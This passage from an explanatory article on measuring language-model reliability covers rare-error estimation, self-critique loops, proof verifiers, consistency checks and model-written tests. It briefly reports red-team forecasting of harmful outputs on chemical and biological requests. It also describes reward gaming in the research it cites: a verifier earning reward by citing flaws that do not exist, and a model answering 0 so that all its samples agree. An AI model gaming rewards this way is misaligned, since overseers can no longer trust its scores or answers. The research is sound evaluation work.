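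The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. No other combination of model and problem gave a factor above about 17, and many gave factors between one and five. Savings tended to grow with the number of votes, because the systematic errors that remain after voting are easier to target. The method also revealed differences between models that ordinary scores would not distinguish. On one problem, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their error rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%.

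Despite the paper's title, its precise estimates are for error rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, or three to four nines of reliability. When a model made no errors in a million draws, the researchers report an upper bound of 0.00053%, which would be five nines. But they drew those answers from a stored pool of 16 to 40 per problem, so this is weaker evidence than a million fresh runs. The method also needs an answer key, a list of what can vary, and some failures to learn from. A programmer could write a template for date ranges fairly easily, but would have trouble writing one for everything a hotel might ask.

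### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones and colleagues get more information from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. For each request, they calculate the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output, often directly from the probabilities it assigns to each word. This works even when the output is far too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. A thousand trials without a failure therefore still give a thousand probabilities, and the largest of them show how the risk grows with the number of requests.

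Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-1,000,000 chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. The method assumes that this number shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

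They tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Claude. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, this fell to 72%. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

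Small risks also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful output, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The forecasts can also help a red team spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that writes many attacks and an expensive one that writes fewer but better attacks. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it gave the better one 79% of the time.

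A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but an estimate that rough is still useful for noticing that a rare failure will probably appear after launch. The researchers assume that later requests come from the same source as the sample, and they did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model.

### Testing every small case

When the inputs are few enough to list, a developer can test them all. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest problem size up to which it gets every case right. In tests published in January 2026, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, a total of 15,876 products, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. It correctly judged whether the number of 1s was odd or even in every string of up to four 0s and 1s, but got 11000 wrong. It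 also accepted a string of 11 parentheses as balanced, although a balanced string must have an even number. These results apply only to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

Models with the same accuracy can have different horizons. Two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller one made its first error at size 34 and the larger at size 43. However, the horizon is an unstable measure, since a single error at size 10 would cut it from 100 to 9.

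Within the horizon, the measured error rate is exactly zero and needs no confidence bound. This applies only to one fixed prompt, with random word choice turned off and no calculator. When Sato tried five wordings of the multiplication prompt, the horizon of one Qwen model ranged from 26 to 43. A model that reliably used a calculator might have no limit, although a model given a calculator could still fail to use it or misreport the result.

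### Agents have become more accurate faster than more reliable

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often an agent can repeat a success. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an opinion essay by arachnemag, cites a test of banking customer service in which the best model completed about 37% of tasks on a single attempt and about 21% on all four attempts. If every task had the same 37% chance of success, the model would have completed only about 2% four times in a row. Many of the failures must therefore have depended on the particular task, as they did in METR's repeated runs.

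Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changes in the task or its tools, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results. Their overall score averages the first three, and they report safety separately.

Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The gains were moderate on simulated customer service and barely visible on GAIA, a set of general research tasks involving web browsing and file handling. Recent models broke rules less often, and most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more.

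These results come from two test sets, with one agent design for each, and another model judged safety. A model that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent, so part of the gap would have to close if accuracy approached 100%, but none of the tested models was near that level.

Rabanser and colleagues also asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. In recent models, the average rating has come closer to the actual success rate. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its ratings don't help the user find the failures. Agents got better at rating their successes higher than their failures on the customer-service tasks. On GAIA they did not improve noticeably, and some of the newest models got worse.

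## Can a model find and correct its own mistakes?

To correct its own work, a model first has to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, and the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested did this poorly on general research tasks. Developers still ask models to review their own output because a review takes little compute and needs no reference answers. A review lowers the error rate only if it fixes more errors than it introduces.

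### Generate, criticise, revise

Self-critique usually runs as a loop. The model writes an answer, lists the answer's faults in response to a second prompt, and revises the answer to remove them in response to a third. The critique and revision steps repeat until the model lists no faults or reaches the maximum number of rounds.

Some loops also use information from outside the model. Suppose the programmer runs the faulty date function on 1–10 March and 2–5 March and pastes the result, 1–5 March, into the next prompt. The prompt now contains the wrong date, so the model no longer has to find the mistake from the code alone. An error message or a search result can help in the same way. Better answers from a loop with such feedback therefore don't show that the model can catch its own errors unaided.

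Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early version of the unaided loop. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) recounts the doubts that soon followed. Huang and colleagues found that the feedback was worse when the model wasn't told whether its answer was right. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues attributed the weakness to poor error detection, and Tyen and colleagues reported that models could correct reasoning errors when given their locations. Since then, developers have trained models on long reasoning that includes corrections, and some models specifically to judge proofs.

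### Where the loop settles

Let *e* be the current error rate. Suppose each round fixes a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. (This *b* is not the verifier's false-accept rate, which had the same letter earlier.) After one round, the wrong answers are those that the model failed to fix plus those that it has just spoiled:

new error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *b*

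If *c* = 40%, *b* = 2% and the starting error rate is 20%, then after the first round 12% of the answers are still wrong and another 1.6% have become wrong, for a total of 13.6%. The second column of the table shows this model, and the third shows a better one with a starting error rate of 2%.

| Rounds of critique | Error rate, starting at 20% | Error rate, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% |
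| 1 | 13.6% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The error rate stops changing when each round spoils as many answers as it fixes, so that *e* × *c* = (1 − *e*) × *b*. Solving for *e* gives

limiting error rate = *b* / (*b* + *c*)

which here is 0.02/0.42, or 4.8%. Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − *b* − *c*, or 0.58, so the first few rounds do most of the work.

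The limit doesn't depend on the starting error rate. The better model ends up with more than twice its original error rate because it starts with few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. Either halving *b* or doubling *c* would lower the limit to 2.4%. To lower the limit to one error in a thousand with *c* still at 40%, the model could spoil only about one right answer in 2,500 per round.

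### Errors the model never recognises

The formula assumes every wrong answer is equally likely to be fixed, which is too optimistic if some errors are systematic. A model that always reads the hotel's 03/04 as 4 March may approve that reading in every review.

Suppose the model never recognises its errors on 5% of inputs, and the earlier values of *b* and *c* apply only to the other 95%. The error rate then settles at 5% + 95% × 4.8%, or about 9.5%. A developer who measured only the first round would underestimate this limit. That round would fix 30% of the wrong answers overall, and putting 30% into the simple formula gives about 6.3%.

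The fix rate may also fall as the easy errors disappear. In addition, the formula does not account for the stopping rule. Many loops end as soon as the critique approves an answer. This protects right answers from further revision, but the model also never returns to a wrong answer it has approved.

### The same error in two places

A model that misses an error may lack the knowledge to spot it, or may have the knowledge but not use it. Tsui separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model continues its own answer, which already contains "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains the wrong answer. One model corrected the error only in the second version.

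Tsui's measure of this "blind spot" is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user, but only 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own answer. This drop, called a blind spot, was 57%. The model's blind spot averaged 41.4% over three sets of questions, while the average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

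Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows their accuracy on trivial questions, on grade-school word problems with errors written by another model, and on harder mathematics with errors that models had made in their own attempts.

| Where the error is | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
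| Model's answer | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's answer, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's answer, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary chat datasets Tsui examined, a typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that signal a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

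These results are strong evidence that models can fail to use what they know, but they don't show that adding "Wait" lowers the error rate in ordinary use. Every question in the test contained an error, so the test gives some idea of *c* but can't be used to estimate *b*, because there were no right answers to spoil.

Errors that models make unprompted are also much harder for them to catch. When Tsui took such errors from three small models and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only about 4% to 11%. They may have had the knowledge to correct more, but the blind spot does not explain most of their errors.

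### Reflection mostly confirms the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this checking in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to mark each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first point as reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the existing answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

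The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because answers that are already right need no correction. When the researchers stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first detected answer, its average error rate was 19.1%, compared with 15.3% when they let it continue. Reflection removed about a fifth of the errors and took up about 30% of the text. Across the eight models, it raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

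Kang and colleagues also measured something close to *c*, the chance that a wrong answer is followed by a right one. In two small models that they had trained on reasoning text, it was between 3.6% and 5.9%. Including more examples of successful correction in the training text did not raise it. If *c* is 5% and *b* is 2%, the loop settles at an error rate of 29%, so a model that started at 20% would get worse. (The 2% is again an assumption, as the study doesn't report how often these two models abandoned a right answer.)

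Training on reflection helped mostly by improving the first answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, also mostly improved first answers. In the two models tested, first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models readily correct planted errors. The results differ partly because Kang and colleagues looked only at what happens after a model gives a complete answer. If a model makes a mistake in its working and fixes it before reaching an answer, they count the correction as part of the first try. Planted errors may also be easier for a model to spot than its own.

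### Training a model to check its own proofs

The best evidence that training can teach a model to find its own mistakes comes from work on mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with a model that, when asked to write a proof and judge it in the same response, tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could, however, use the verifier's comments to improve the proof.

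The researchers first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But the verifier could still earn reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing flaws that didn't exist. To prevent this, the researchers added a meta-verifier, a model trained to judge whether the flaws described in a critique are real. The average quality of the verifier's critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

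The model that wrote the proofs then had to review them too. The proof's score made up 76% of its reward, and the accuracy of its review made up the rest. A fatally flawed proof that the model rated perfect earned nothing, the same proof with an accurate review earned up to 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate review earned 1. The model therefore got more reward for reporting a mistake than for leaving it out of the review, and the most for fixing it first.

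For the hardest problems, this one model wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 reviews. Expert graders found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. These scores don't isolate the effect of self-critique, because the model also generated many proofs to choose from. But on problems it did not fully solve, it could usually identify the real faults in its proofs, which shows that it did not simply approve all its own work.

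Smaller models gain less. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that in an untrained loop the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. A model can find a flaw more easily when it has a correct solution to compare with, so they trained Qwen3-8B to give the same feedback without seeing the solution that it would have given with it.

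On problems that Qwen3-8B usually failed, the trained verifier raised accuracy at the end of the loop from 20.6% to 27.4%. On problems that the model had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, the loop reached 5.5%. The loop outperformed Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, which scored 17.8% and 2.7% on the two sets without a verifier. But the loop still left most of the problems unsolved, and training the verifier required reference solutions.

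### What trained verifiers still miss

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built a successor to the DeepSeek system from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. One version could check another's proof, so the checking was not purely self-critique. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments, eight from each of two versions.

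The system entered the 2026 Olympiad, where the official graders gave it 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. The four proofs that its checkers had accepted all received full marks. The other two problems earned one point each, less than the automatic scoring had given them. Both the system's own verifier and a jury of three models from other companies put the total at about 32.

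The researchers then examined 300 proofs from their practice problems, using the same jury as the standard. The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs the system had accepted. One lost a point over a formality. The other scored zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. This proof had received full marks in all 16 judgments, and it also received them in eight more from the third version of the model, so even requiring all 24 to agree would not have caught the error.

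The unanimity rule already rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury rated correct. Requiring only 14 of 16 votes would have reduced this to 59% but raised the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 1% to 17%. The jury may also have missed errors, since it consists of models.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 888 university-level proofs written by various other models, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted about 27% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected fewer than 4% of the valid proofs but accepted 62% of the invalid ones.

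The researchers also trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and on proofs repaired using the experts' advice. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if it passed every time. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the verifier still accepted 15% of the invalid ones and rejected 21% of the valid ones. If half of all submitted proofs were wrong, then by Bayes' rule about 16% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. The rate on ordinary proofs would probably be lower, because the researchers had chosen plausible proofs on which an earlier verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

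Two-thirds of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and another 22% had structural faults, such as a missing part of the argument. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, only 2 of its 94 failed proofs had structural faults, but as a judge it accepted 25 proofs with such faults. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that can avoid an error in its own proofs can't necessarily spot it in another proof.

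Better training data could reduce these misses, but expert labels are scarce. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a way to generate labels using Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The method translates proofs from ordinary language into Lean, separates mathematical errors from syntax errors, and uses the results to label the steps of the original proofs, which produced 10,634 labelled proofs. The verifier trained on them reads ordinary language and doesn't run Lean, so it can still accept a wrong proof.

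## What does agreement among a model's own answers show?

A model that approves its own mistake on review may still give a different answer when asked the question again. Consistency probing uses this by comparing several of the model's answers, so nobody has to judge whether any one of them is right.

### Counting matching answers

The simplest method is majority voting over repeated answers, which researchers also call self-consistency. The share of responses that give the winning answer can serve as a confidence score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which the model PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of a set of grade-school word problems with a single answer and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 answers.

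The gains level off, as they did in Bay and Yearick's records. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct harder mathematics problems and increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they used voting or scoring models to choose a final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same increase in samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

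### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two sentences can give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are after grouping them by meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question.

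Suppose a guest asks a hotel's chatbot when breakfast ends, and the programmer samples ten answers. Seven mean 10:30, two mean 10:00 and one means 11:00. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, that group adds −*p* ln *p* to the entropy:

| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| 10:00 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 11:00 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.802 |

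Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. If all ten sentences were worded differently, a program that compared only the wording would also report 2.30, even though seven of them agree. (This version uses only counts. The standard version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, and the two perform about equally well.)

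The entropy is 0.802 whether breakfast really ends at 10:30 or at 10:00, because the calculation uses only the sizes of the groups.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models are now old, but the comparison shows that grouping answers by meaning helps.

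The method can also check longer texts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, then split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it would answer and compared new answers to those questions with the original claim. This found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

But grouping answers can go wrong. When some answers gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others as 1998, the method treated them as different and flagged a correct answer. The researchers designed the method only for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They warn that it does not help with errors a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time.

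### Asking linked questions

Logical probes change the question in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. A paraphrase should get the same answer and a negation the opposite one. If one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

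That example comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which tests systems whose answers people can't grade. One is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so the rating shouldn't change.

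On 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. If two ratings of the same position differ by 0.5, at least one must be off by 0.25 or more, whatever the true value is. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

When Fluri and colleagues let the program search eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. That fits a power law with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.9, so reducing failures takes a disproportionately large increase in search, similar to the steep resource requirements Barak described for neural networks.

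The same researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo on bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model denied bail but then approved it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. Each pair of decisions makes no sense, and we can see this without knowing the right decision in any of these cases.

### What a contradiction proves

Contradictions also put a minimum on the error rate. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions twice each, and on 30 of them the two answers exclude each other. Each of those 30 pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, or 15%. In general, if a share *r* of the pairs contradict each other, then

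average error rate ≥ *r*/2

The developer doesn't need to know any of the correct answers, but the contradictions have to be real. Two different answers about the date 03/04 may both be defensible if nobody has specified whether the day or the month comes first, and a supposed paraphrase may change the meaning of a question.

Among the ten breakfast answers, 23 of the 45 pairs conflict, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 26%. Counting directly gives a slightly higher minimum of 30%, because at most seven of the ten answers can be right.

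Agreement between answers does not put an upper limit on how many of them are wrong. In the developer's test, both answers in each of the 70 matching pairs could be right, or both could be wrong. For yes-or-no questions, the overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 85%. If every pair matched, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Recent models still contradict themselves, even when they score well on ordinary tests. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to a question with answers to logically rewritten versions of it. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but was consistent across all versions for only 60.3% of them. So on at least 38.6% of the questions, it answered the original correctly but got a rewritten version wrong. GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy on the originals and was consistent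 on 86.6%.

### Errors that repeat every time

Agreement can still be useful evidence if models rarely repeat the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this. They called an error self-consistent if a model's default answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples than the smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

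Semantic entropy can't detect self-consistent errors because the answers don't vary in meaning. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.88 at separating correct answers from varying errors, but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier that uses the model's internal activity did better, but its score also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence.

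A model's error rate can halve while its unanimous answers become only slightly more reliable. Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions. It is unanimous on 640 of the 800 it gets right and on 50 of the 200 it gets wrong, so about 7.2% of its unanimous answers are wrong. Now suppose a larger model is wrong on only 100 questions but is still unanimous on 50 of them. If it is unanimous on 80% of the questions it gets right, as the first model was, about 6.5% of its unanimous answers are wrong.

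Reasoning at length before answering may make a model's remaining errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised this chance from 30% to 49%. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of problems and both model sizes. Differences in training can't explain the result, because the same model answered with and without reasoning.

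With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right also fell by a factor of about 2.7, so reasoning did not make voting less accurate overall. The result matters more for someone who uses agreement to decide which answers to trust.

Althoubi cites work by Ding in which GPT-4.1 answered a set of difficult science questions and was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from students' separate runs and nobody recorded which version of the model they used. Some of the agreement came from the order of the multiple-choice options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

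### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

It is hard to judge whether a 60% forecast was right, even after the event, but we can immediately check whether it is consistent with the forecaster's other forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. If the forecaster will bet at those odds, a trader can sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the candidate wins and one that pays a dollar if not. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not the candidate wins.

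Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this sure profit into a measure of inconsistency. They assume a market in which prices move as people trade, so the amounts are smaller than in the ticket example. If the forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

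This value is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. It is about 0.04 when both are 60%, and about 0.01 when one is 50% and the other is 60%. The researchers used the second value as the threshold for failing a check. They applied ten logical rules, including negation, paraphrase and implication. On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 27% of the implication checks.

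More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the sure profit with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not). The correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) ranked models by the consistency and by the accuracy of their stock forecasts, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency can therefore help compare forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes.

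Making a forecaster more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate, since a stronger model may simply be better at both. A forecaster could pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the sure profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies, the model did better on the rules they had targeted, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues found a similar limit when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

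### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train a model for agreement, which doesn't require an answer key. In majority-vote training, the model answers each problem several times and earns a reward for every answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even when that answer is wrong.

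When a model is trained with a reward for agreement among its own answers, accuracy can improve at first, because the most common answer is often right, but later it may collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a training run in which the reward jumped while accuracy on new problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of how this happens. A small Qwen model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a question about the speed of a wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward both times.

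Majority-vote training doesn't always fail this way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when it can replace training on verified answers, and whether wrong votes push the model in a common direction across a batch of problems. If they don't, wrong votes on individual problems may do little lasting damage.

Training on logical consistency has a similar weakness. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes training models so that their verdict on a whole set of rules fits their verdicts on the individual rules. Qwen3-8B became much more consistent, but it did so by answering yes to almost every question about a whole set. A larger Gemma model did not start answering this way.

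The best results come from training that uses actual outcomes as well as consistency. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts for groups of related questions. The training penalised both inconsistency and forecasts that turned out to be wrong. On later questions, the revised forecasts had a Brier score 9.3% better than the originals, and the three measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

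Yuan and colleagues' other methods show that consistency alone did not produce this gain. When an untrained model revised the forecasts, they became perfectly consistent, but their Brier score got 4% worse. Averaging ten separate forecasts for each question improved the score by 6.6% but removed only about half the inconsistency. The trained model also relied on GPT-5.1's written reasoning, and without that reasoning the improvement shrank to 2.7%.

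Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after Qwen3-8B was trained on forecasting questions, its sure-loss violations on the consistency checks by Paleka and colleagues fell by 15% overall, although the model did worse on the negation check.

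## What do generated tests prove about generated code?

A model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. With code, a developer can run tests as well as compare answers. But if a model wrote the tests, the expected results are also the model's answers, and they may be wrong for the same reason as the code.

### Keeping the programs that pass

In the usual procedure, the model writes several candidate versions of the date function from its description and, in a separate request, writes tests from the same description. A script then runs every test on every version. The simplest rule is to keep a version that passes all the tests, and to sample more if none does.

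That rule fails when a test is wrong, because one wrong prediction rejects every correct function. CodeT, a method that Bei Chen and colleagues published in 2022, therefore ranks functions and tests together. It puts functions that pass exactly the same tests into a group, then multiplies the number of functions in the group by the number of tests they pass, and selects the group with the highest score.

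Suppose the model writes 20 functions and 10 tests, and the hotel wants touching date ranges, such as 1–5 March and 6–9 March, merged into one. Seven of the tests don't involve touching ranges, two pass only if the ranges stay separate, and one passes only if they are merged.

| What the functions do | Functions | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave touching ranges apart | 12 | 9 | 108 |
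| Merge touching ranges | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Always keep the second end date | 3 | 5 | 15 |

CodeT rejects the functions with the careless end-date mistake, but it ranks functions based on the popular misreading of the request above the correct one. Like majority voting, it does not filter out mistakes that most samples share.

### When code and tests share a misreading

If all the tests expect touching ranges to stay apart, nothing in the results looks wrong:

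| Input | Function returns | Test expects | Hotel wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 and 4–9 March | 1–9 March | 1–9 March | 1–9 March |
| 1–10 and 2–5 March | 1–10 March | 1–10 March | 1–10 March |
| 1–5 and 6–9 March | two ranges | two ranges | 1–9 March |

A function can pass every generated test and still be wrong if the model based both the code and the tests on the same misreading of an ambiguous request. Writing more tests won't help as long as the model reads the request the same way. The programmer could clarify the request by adding one sentence, but only after noticing the ambiguity. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) warns against mistaking a passing test suite for proof, and concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

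Tests are even less independent if the model sees the code before writing them. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked five models to write ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. For each task, they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the problem set's own tests, and dropped the task if even that solution failed more than half. Tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without seeing it. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

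Both rates would be higher on ordinary faults, because the researchers deliberately kept faults that are hard to detect. Writing the tests first still left three-quarters of these faults undetected. Hiding the code removes one source of shared error, but the same model still interprets the same description for both the code and the tests.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) deals with the common case where code has no description. It proposes that the model write a description from the code, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. This may keep small slips, such as the wrong end date, out of the tests. It seems less likely to help with touching ranges, since a description of a function that leaves them separate could easily list that as intended behaviour.

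Different models can share a misreading too. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes asking Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python a one-line C function that adds 1 to a whole number. All three gave the same translation, and none mentioned that it behaves differently for very large numbers. In C, adding 1 to the largest number the integer type can hold has no defined result, whereas Python returns a larger number. A test on 5 or 500 would pass in both languages.

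Trail of Bits also describes a case where a project's existing tests caught a mistake in generated code. Claude rewrote part of a plagiarism detector to stop it from crashing. The crash disappeared, but so did the program's output, and the tests failed. They were written before the rewrite, so they could not have copied any mistake in it.

### What coverage and mutation scores leave out

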